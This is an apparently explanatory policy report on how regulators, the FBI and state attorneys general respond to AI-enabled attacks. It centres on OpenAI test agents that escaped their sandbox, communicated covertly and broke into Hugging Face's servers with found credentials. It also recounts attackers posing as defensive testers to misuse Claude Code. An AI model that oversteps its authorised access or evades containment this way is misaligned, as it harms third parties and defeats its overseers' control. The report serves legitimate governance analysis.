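# Who Responds to AI-Enabled Attacks: Frontier AI Regulators, the FBI and State Attorneys General

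## The agencies, the attacks and the kinds of rule

An AI-enabled attack is a crime or hostile act, such as a computer intrusion, a fraud or a bioweapon plot, that an AI model carries out or materially helps with. Several government bodies share the response to such attacks. In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) may look for the attacker while a cyber defence agency helps the victim. A state attorney general may sue a company whose product played a part, and another office may check whether the model's developer followed safety rules that were in place before the attack. In the European Union, national police and prosecutors pursue the attacker, and the European Commission supervises the developers of the most powerful models under the EU AI Act.

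The bodies that supervise developers of "frontier" models, the most capable models available, are new. Most of the other agencies are much older, and the laws they enforce against hacking and fraud apply whatever tool the offender used. If these agencies already respond to attacks, what should a frontier AI regulator and its rules be for? The answer may well depend on the attack, since only some attacks leave evidence with a developer who can be asked for it.

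### Regulators, investigators and civil enforcers

A regulator sets duties in advance, or takes them from a statute, and checks whether companies meet them. It can often demand documents or carry out inspections without showing that anybody suffered harm. Aviation authorities, for example, examine an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. To punish a company, a regulator generally has to show that the company broke a duty, but not that an accident followed.

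A criminal investigator starts from a suspected offence. In the United States, a judge will sign a search warrant only on probable cause, which means a reasonable factual basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. Prosecutors must then prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, they must prove that the accused knew or intended something, which is much harder when nobody typed the instructions for the attack.

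Civil enforcers bring lawsuits, in which they usually have to show only that their account of the facts is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. Many consumer protection laws do not require proof that a company meant to mislead anyone. A successful suit can lead to money penalties, refunds for consumers and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), but not a prison sentence.

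*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists seven factors that shape AI legislation and puts the choice between preventing harm and responding to it first. Regulators mostly handle prevention. The two overlap, because the prospect of prosecution or a lawsuit deters people beforehand, and a regulator may fine a company long after the damage.

### Who the agencies are

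The FBI is the main investigative agency of the US Justice Department. Its agents gather evidence, and federal prosecutors, who belong to the same department, decide whether to bring charges. Their main statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030. President Trump gave the department new priorities for hacking cases in June 2026. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is Executive Order 14409, he told the Attorney General, who heads the department, to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. A president cannot create a crime by executive order, so the instruction affects which cases prosecutors take up first but does not change their burden of proof.

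The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the government's civilian networks and helps critical infrastructure operators protect theirs. It does not bring criminal charges, and its binding directives apply to federal agencies, not private companies. The same executive order gave it 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of federal systems and help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

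A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies under state law and, in some states, prosecute crimes. Much of the work is enforcing consumer protection statutes. The attorneys general of California and New York also enforce their states' frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act respectively.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does similar consumer protection work at the federal level. It can investigate companies and take them to court over unfair or deceptive practices, whatever technology they sell. It cannot prosecute crimes and refers suspected ones to the Justice Department.

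A frontier AI regulator is a public body responsible for supervising developers of the most capable AI models, whether or not it can punish them. The European Commission can fine developers, while some American bodies involved in this supervision do little more than receive reports or run tests.

### No federal regulator with binding powers

The United States has no federal frontier AI regulator with binding powers. The closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed such agreements, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

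Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary channel, through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, according to the text in the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

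The newest arrangements are also voluntary. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on October 15, 2026 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had commissioned a study of AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. In early December, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the task force to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. No law compels the companies to do this, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI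 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The government has stopped a company from offering its models by using export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by July 1 the Commerce Department had given permission for the models to return.

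Some observers therefore doubt that "voluntary" is still the right word. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that a framework the administration had not yet made public amounted to a licensing scheme for models. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

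In practice, a developer that has watched the government cut off a rival's foreign users has good reason to cooperate with a review it could in theory refuse. But under this informal pressure, developers have no published duties to meet, and outsiders can't tell which models the government covers or what would happen if a developer refused. Three bills or drafts now before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which suggests that no such regulator exists yet.

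### Three kinds of attack

The first kind of attack is misuse of a hosted model, which is one that its developer runs and can monitor. Suppose a man with a paid chatbot account uses the model to write a program that locks a dental clinic's patient records, and then demands a ransom. (This example and the two below are invented.) The man is an ordinary criminal suspect. The developer may have a record of every request he made, and it can close his account the same day.

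An unprompted attack by an agent has no such suspect. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites and running programs. Suppose a furniture company asks one to collect shipping prices, and a freight firm's website blocks the agent. The agent finds a password left in a public file, logs in to the freight firm's server and copies the price list. Nobody told the agent to attack anyone, though people built it, sold it and gave it the task.

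The third kind is an attack with a model out of reach, meaning an open-weight, stolen or foreign model that no domestic developer controls. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Suppose a gang downloads such a model, retrains it until it no longer refuses criminal requests, and uses it on rented computers abroad to break into a water utility. There are suspects again, possibly in a country that will not hand them over, but the developer has no account to close and no record of what the gang asked.

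These categories will be less distinct in real cases. If the furniture company had told its agent to get the prices "by any means", a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would disagree about whether the intrusion was unprompted. A hosted model also becomes a model out of reach if somebody steals its weights.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules about AI differ in what triggers them. A model-based rule applies because of a property of an AI model, most often the computing power used to train it. Developers know that figure before anyone knows what the model can do. CSIS found that US state bills often set a high computing threshold, borrowed from an executive order by President Biden, and add thresholds for computing cost or revenue. The NSA designates covered frontier models based on a different property, their measured hacking ability.

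Use-based rules apply because of what someone does with an AI system, whichever model they use. The CFAA works this way in effect, although Congress wrote it long before AI agents existed. Unauthorised access is a crime whether the intruder used a frontier model, a small free one or none. Other use-based rules mention AI explicitly. Curl and Rozenshtein point to an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, and to laws in nearly every state against sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

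An entity-based rule applies to a developer because of characteristics of the company, such as its size or research spending. Bank supervision is similar, since the bank holds the licence and supervisors examine the whole institution as well as particular loans. One statute can combine different types of rule. SB 53 uses a computing threshold to identify the models, then a revenue threshold to identify the developers with the heaviest duties.

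The choice of trigger affects which agency can use a rule. An FBI agent enforces a use-based rule by finding whoever broke it. A computing threshold doesn't help with that, but a regulator can use it to decide whom to watch before anything has happened. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, however, the further upstream a rule applies, away from users and towards models and chips, the less precisely it can separate harmful uses from good ones.

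### The 2023 proposal and its open question

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for regulating at the level of the model. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They observed that many existing and proposed AI rules depended on where people used a model, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. They thought such rules valuable but likely to miss some of the most severe risks, because a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not noticed, the safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread through open release, theft or imitation to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach. In one of their examples, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within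 a week users had posted them on several websites.

The second reason describes misuse of a hosted model fairly well, and the third describes an attack using a model that is out of reach. Unprompted attacks by agents were a smaller part of the argument. Of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, the closest is evading human control through deception, but an agent can log in with somebody else's password without deceiving its user.

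The authors proposed safety standards for developers, reporting requirements that would let officials see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, they considered a supervisory authority that could name offenders publicly, fine them and, in grave cases, bar them from the market. They also considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, and noted that a government could license either the activity or the company. They would have limited licensing to the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They also warned that rushed rules could become fixed too early and slow down safety research.

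In their example of a grave case, a company repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, breaching the standards and defying the regulator's instructions. The supervisory authority acts against the company, and presumably someone else pursues the cybercriminals.

In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues declined to give an opinion on which new or existing agencies would be suited to serve as the supervisory authority, though they called the matter "of course a very important question". They said the agency would need expert staff, so that it did not have to take companies' word for things, and possibly powers to demand information, visit sites, require audits and receive reports of serious accidents. The FBI, the FTC and the state attorneys general already have some of those investigative powers, which they can use once they suspect that somebody has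 broken the law. Their powers much less clearly include routine access to a model before anyone has misused it.

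## Who acted after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Several hundred agents attacked at once, though nobody had told them to. Over the next four months, sixteen state attorneys general, a senator and the FTC took up the matter. The FBI had apparently heard about the attack before any of them but said nothing in public.

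### The attack and its discovery

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, from Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the total from the company's later report as 17,613. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Their report counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face (cited in Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

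Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the attackers' access on July 13. When staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Similar filters did not hinder OpenAI's agents during the attack, because OpenAI had switched off its own filters against hacking for the test.

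Hugging Face did not know at first who the attacker was. On July 16 it wrote that the agents might be running on a jailbroken hosted model (one whose restrictions had been bypassed) or on an unrestricted open-weight model. The first would have been misuse of a hosted model and the second an attack with a model out of reach, but neither guess was right. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Other victims will probably be just as unsure, so the agency that takes the first call may have to start work before anybody knows what kind of attack it is.

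OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion a week after it ended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert led staff to the agents' activity on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company told the public on July 21. In its technical report, OpenAI added that it had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The two companies identified the source of the attack by sharing information, apparently without help from any government investigator.

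Other accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. Two people told Reuters that the company realised its agent was responsible after Hugging Face's post of July 16, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not say which. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. A few days' difference could decide whether a company has met a reporting deadline. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report the incidents it covers.

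OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI now says it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. No government agency appears to have known about them at the time.

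### The official acts in order

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did | Did OpenAI have to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | Reported the intrusion to law enforcement | Nobody had yet identified OpenAI |
| July, exact day not public | OpenAI | Communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson | No known demand |
| August 3 | 15 state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to keep records and stop its hacking tests | No, but destroying evidence could bring penalties in a later lawsuit |
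| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general | Announced a subpoena | Yes |
| September | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation | No subpoena announced yet |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley | Sent 16 questions, due October 1 | Not without a Senate subpoena |
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit | Sued OpenAI in San Francisco | Yes, in court |
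| October 1 | California's attorney general | Announced a subpoena | Yes |
| Mid-October | FTC | Confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI in San Francisco | Yes, in court |
| December 4 | European Commission | Planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a press report | No formal case yet |

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the August letter. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the other signatories, from Alabama to Utah. All fifteen were Republicans (Whitford, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The attorneys general of California and New York, who enforce their states' frontier AI laws, did not sign.

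The signatories based their letter on news reports and the two companies' posts. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they listed eleven categories of material for OpenAI to preserve, including records of any earlier intrusion by its models. They also told the company not to punish protected whistleblowing and to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking.

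By then OpenAI had disabled the test involved, on July 20, and stopped all use of the main research model, on July 25. The states asked it to stop a whole class of testing until it could show that it could do such work "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not say what evidence would be enough or which office would judge it. A developer that gave up these tests would know less about how dangerous its models were. An attorney general can reasonably ask a company to stop a dangerous practice, but setting the conditions for restarting it requires technical staff and continuing access, which a regulator is more likely to have.

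Alabama followed the request with a subpoena for documents, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on August 24. The office wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. It issued the subpoena under section 8-19-9 of the state code and addressed it to OpenAI's foundation and subsidiaries as well as the main company. The announcement came exactly six weeks after the intrusion ended, and this seems to be the first time any government had publicly ordered OpenAI to hand over evidence about it.

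Two days later OpenAI published its technical report. The report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's separate analysis is 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, so their review excluded the warnings in May, in June and on July 5.

Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, objected to this arrangement. In a letter to OpenAI, he accused the company of withholding important details and wrote that the outside reviewers had "limited visibility" into the causes and aftermath of the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* dates the letter to Wednesday, September 9. Stanciuc's (2026) *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports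 that Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer and said that continuing to test after the behaviour came to light was reckless. One of his questions was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" A congressional inquiry can uncover facts and lead to legislation, but it cannot punish a company for the attack. OpenAI told Kapko that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

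The outside review also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the employees confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. It isn't clear whether their actions would count as the protected whistleblowing mentioned in the August letter.

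Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), based in New York, sued OpenAI on September 29, before any government had. It accused OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute and brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group is not seeking damages but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. The lawsuit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own.

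LASST was not the victim of the attack, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST argues that it has standing, the right to sue, because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. A court could reject that argument without deciding whether OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California's investigation grew as more incidents came to light. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and that the October subpoena covered "incidents", in the plural. According to Duball, OpenAI said on September 30 that it had notified 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models.

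Bonta sued on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. In the complaint, his office said OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accused the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that he had asked OpenAI for comment. No court has yet tested the allegations. If they are accurate, subpoenas alone did not get the state a full account.

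The FTC's part is less visible. Duball mentioned press reports at the end of September that the commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had confirmed the subpoenas and that the probe had begun in the summer, so the FTC may have started as early as the states did.

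Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

### The FBI and the Justice Department

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16. Fox Business, citing Reuters, reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's account of the statement gives no date and does not name the authorities. OpenAI's August 26 post does not mention these communications.

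The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business and to Combs (2026), whose *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* was published on July 23. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have confirmed an investigation since then. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the department generally refuses to confirm investigations before it files charges. FBI agents may have interviewed staff at both companies, or they may have closed the case once they learned the intrusion came from a test gone wrong.

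There are some reasons to expect the second outcome. Delangue said that Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and prosecutors may be reluctant to bring a case when the victim takes that view and no one ordered the attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote to KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, with an indictment or sanctions to follow eventually.

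### Duties to act

None of the American agencies in this chronology had to open a case, because prosecutors, attorneys general, the FTC and Senate committees all choose which matters to pursue. The companies had few clear duties either. Data breach laws might have required Hugging Face to notify people if the agents took their personal information, but it disclosed the attack before it had finished checking whether they had. As KQED explained, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report to California, because the law covers only incidents with much graver consequences and excludes this kind of safety test. Most of what the attorneys general knew in early August came from what the two companies had chosen to publish or what insiders had told reporters.

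Neither CISA, the cyber defence agency, nor CAISI has visibly taken part in the response. Either could be among the unnamed authorities OpenAI contacted, and CISA may have had little to do once Hugging Face had contained the damage. Timing explains CAISI's absence less well, because it has agreements to test OpenAI's models before release. But the model that drove most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing might never have covered it.

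## Who leads while an attack is under way

During the intrusion at Hugging Face, the attackers had to be removed and identified. US federal policy treats these as separate jobs. The FBI leads threat response, which means investigating an attack and identifying and stopping the attacker. CISA handles asset response, which means helping victims contain the damage and restore their systems. The two agencies are supposed to work at the same time.

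This division comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, which President Obama signed that July. The directive also makes the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the lead for a third job, intelligence support, which means analysing wider threats and finding gaps in what the government knows.

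Federal agencies do all three jobs in any cyber incident, but the directive names lead agencies only for "significant" ones, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An attack that shut down a city's water supply would surely qualify, but a ransom demand against one dental clinic probably wouldn't. In that case, the clinic would deal with whichever FBI office or police force took its call.

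The definition of a cyber incident covers an unprompted attack by an AI agent, because it does not depend on anyone's intent. Threat response fits such an attack less well, because threat response mostly involves tracking down and disrupting an adversary. If the attacker is a cooperative company's software, the most urgent step may be to ask the company to switch it off.

### The first hours and days

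According to the FBI's first public cyber strategy, published in September 2026, the bureau has 56 field offices and can send specialists within hours of a significant incident. They collect technical evidence, look for signs of the same attacker elsewhere and warn other targets, some of which don't yet know that anyone has broken in. If a victim has sent money to a fraudster, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team works with banks to freeze the transfer. Over the following days or weeks, agents may seize servers and cryptocurrency or, with a court's authorisation, use their own hacking tools.

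CISA's staff meanwhile help the victim fix the weakness that let the attacker in, and they look for other organisations with the same weakness. This work can conflict with the investigation. A hospital may want to wipe its computers and restore them from backups immediately, while an investigator wants copies of the disks first. PPD-41 tells responders to balance the investigation against a quick return to normal operations, but gives no rule for deciding which comes first.

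Whichever federal agency first hears of an attack must rapidly notify the others, so a victim should not have to know which one to call. In a significant incident, agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which normally consists of the three lead agencies and may include state governments, foreign partners and private companies. Members keep their own powers and control of their staff. An AI developer or CAISI, the federal model-testing office, could join the group, although the directive reserves no place for either.

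Federal responders also generally leave it to the victim to tell the public. That may partly explain why the FBI said so little about Hugging Face.

Local police respond first when there is a physical scene. They secure it, look after the injured and interview witnesses, often before anyone suspects that AI was involved. They also take reports of fraud and small intrusions, but few departments can examine a compromised server or trace an attacker abroad, so they usually pass such cases to the FBI or a state agency. Local police can ask state judges for warrants to search a suspect's devices and online accounts. The FBI's field offices are supposed to coordinate with them on incident response and dealing with victims.

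### What remains of the 2016 arrangement

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the White House planned to re-examine it, but the FBI still cited it in September 2026 as the basis for leading threat response. The FBI's role has changed the least. The Record's *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* counts 50 coordinated disruption operations since the start of 2025, but says the FBI's new strategy has no implementation plan yet.

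PPD-41 assigned the intelligence lead to the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which no longer has that role. In August 2025, ODNI, then led by Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that would move the centre's core functions to other parts of the organisation. Its *Fact Sheet* described the centre as redundant because other intelligence staff already monitored cyber threats (ODNI, 2025). ODNI may still do the same work, but a responder would have to find out who now does it.

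CISA's losses matter more to victims. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. President Trump proposed cutting up to 766 more full-time jobs in his next budget. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. One industry source said companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

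In January, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, defended the smaller agency before a House committee, saying "We have the staff that we need," according to Cybersecurity Dive. His successor, Nick Andersen, has been hiring again. By September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, with priority given to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Hiring all of them would replace only part of the staff the agency lost.

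In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, which had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026). At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about budget and staffing, according to Geller's *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026).

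CISA has also had to share some of its work on software flaws. Executive Order 14409, the June order on AI and security, put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse that would use AI to find software flaws and coordinate their repair, according to the Federal Register. CISA has a supporting role. Axios described an earlier draft of this plan as a shift away from CISA's central role in warning about exploitable flaws.

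It is unclear whether victims now get worse help. Axios noted that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, and large companies often hire private incident response firms. Small water utilities and rural hospitals have fewer alternatives. In March, another executive order directed CISA to give state and local authorities more training and technical help, but EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* found no detailed plan for how the agency would do this with its limited capacity.

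### Biological plots

PPD-41 does not cover a person who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. The FBI leads here too, mainly because preparing a biological weapon is a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 175. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, issued by President George W. Bush in 2003, also gives the Attorney General the lead in investigating terrorist threats inside the country, generally through the FBI. President Trump later ordered a review of that directive, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, but the FBI's power to investigate crimes doesn't depend on it.

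A supplier, relative or AI developer reporting a suspected plot usually first calls an FBI field office, where an agent specialises in weapons of mass destruction. The FBI judges, with scientists' help, whether the threat is credible. Agents then search for the material and send samples to the Laboratory Response Network, which can identify dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the network with partners that include the FBI. If nobody has been exposed, the health agencies mostly advise.

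Health agencies do much more after a release. State and local health departments find the people who are ill or exposed, and the CDC supports them with laboratory work and epidemiologists. The Department of Health and Human Services can send drugs and vaccines from the national stockpile. FBI agents and epidemiologists may interview patients together, because both need to know where the patients have been.

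Health workers may well notice a secret release before investigators do. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, a doctor in Florida suspected the disease in a patient before the authorities knew that anyone had mailed the bacteria. A patient's illness would not show whether an AI model had helped the attacker, so police would probably learn of the model's role only after finding a suspect and searching that person's devices or accounts.

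### How responders learn of an attack

Most private victims of a cyberattack have no general federal duty to tell CISA about it while it is happening. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to change that for operators of important services. Once its implementing rule takes effect, covered organisations must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

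CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) attributed a delay in this year's public meetings to a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

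Even if it were in force, CIRCIA would leave two gaps for AI-enabled attacks. It requires only the organisation that suffers the incident to report, so a developer that notices a customer using its model to attack someone else would not have to report under it. Reports may also come too late, because a company that used its full 72 hours could report an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face after it had ended.

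The 72-hour limit may still be reasonable. Staff trying to save a network have little time for forms, and a late report can still help CISA warn the next victim. Many commenters asked for a narrower rule and less paperwork. But the delay means that early warning of a fast attack will depend on voluntary calls, FBI monitoring, or a developer noticing what its model is doing.

### How police get chat logs

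When a suspect has used a hosted model, the developer may hold a record of the plan in the suspect's own words. US access to such records depends largely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when providers of communication and remote computing services may hand over customers' data. Congress wrote it long before chatbots, and lawyers can argue about whether a conversation with a model fits its categories. The usual routes, assuming it applies, are these:

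| What police want | How they ask | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the company deleting records | Preservation request | No judge; the company keeps existing records for 90 days, and police can renew once |
| Name, payment details, login times and network addresses | Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation |
| Other records about the account, but not the chats | Court order | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material |
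| The chats themselves | Search warrant, in normal practice | Probable cause |
| Chats or account records in an emergency | Request that the company may refuse | The company's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury |

As written, parts of the 1986 law let police obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that people have a constitutional expectation of privacy in their emails, and investigators have generally used warrants for content since then.

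Investigators can also use a warrant to identify the person who wrote a particular prompt. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a federal warrant in which Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI for information about a ChatGPT user. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using the chatbot and shared some of the prompts, but the investigators did not know who the suspect was.

The emergency rule, in 18 U.S.C. 2702, is quicker because no judge is involved. It allows disclosure but does not require it, and a developer can use it without waiting for police to ask. The danger must be to a person, so the rule might cover an attack on a hospital's ventilators but would rarely cover the theft of a price list. For a purely financial intrusion, a developer would need another exception, such as the one for protecting its own rights or property, or would have to wait for legal process.

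The rule can also delay emergency disclosures to foreign police by hours. The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body, so a developer may have to send the chats through a US agency. But a looser rule would let governments, including repressive ones, obtain very personal conversations by declaring an emergency.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers, police would usually have to seize the machine to recover any chats.

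### Three cases involving hosted models

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest known account of a developer responding to an attack in progress. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

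Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities, which it did not name. It disclosed the attack publicly in November. Unlike any single victim, the company could see activity against many victims at once. It also did much of what PPD-41 calls threat response, including attributing the attack to a foreign government. Outsiders had little technical evidence to check that attribution.

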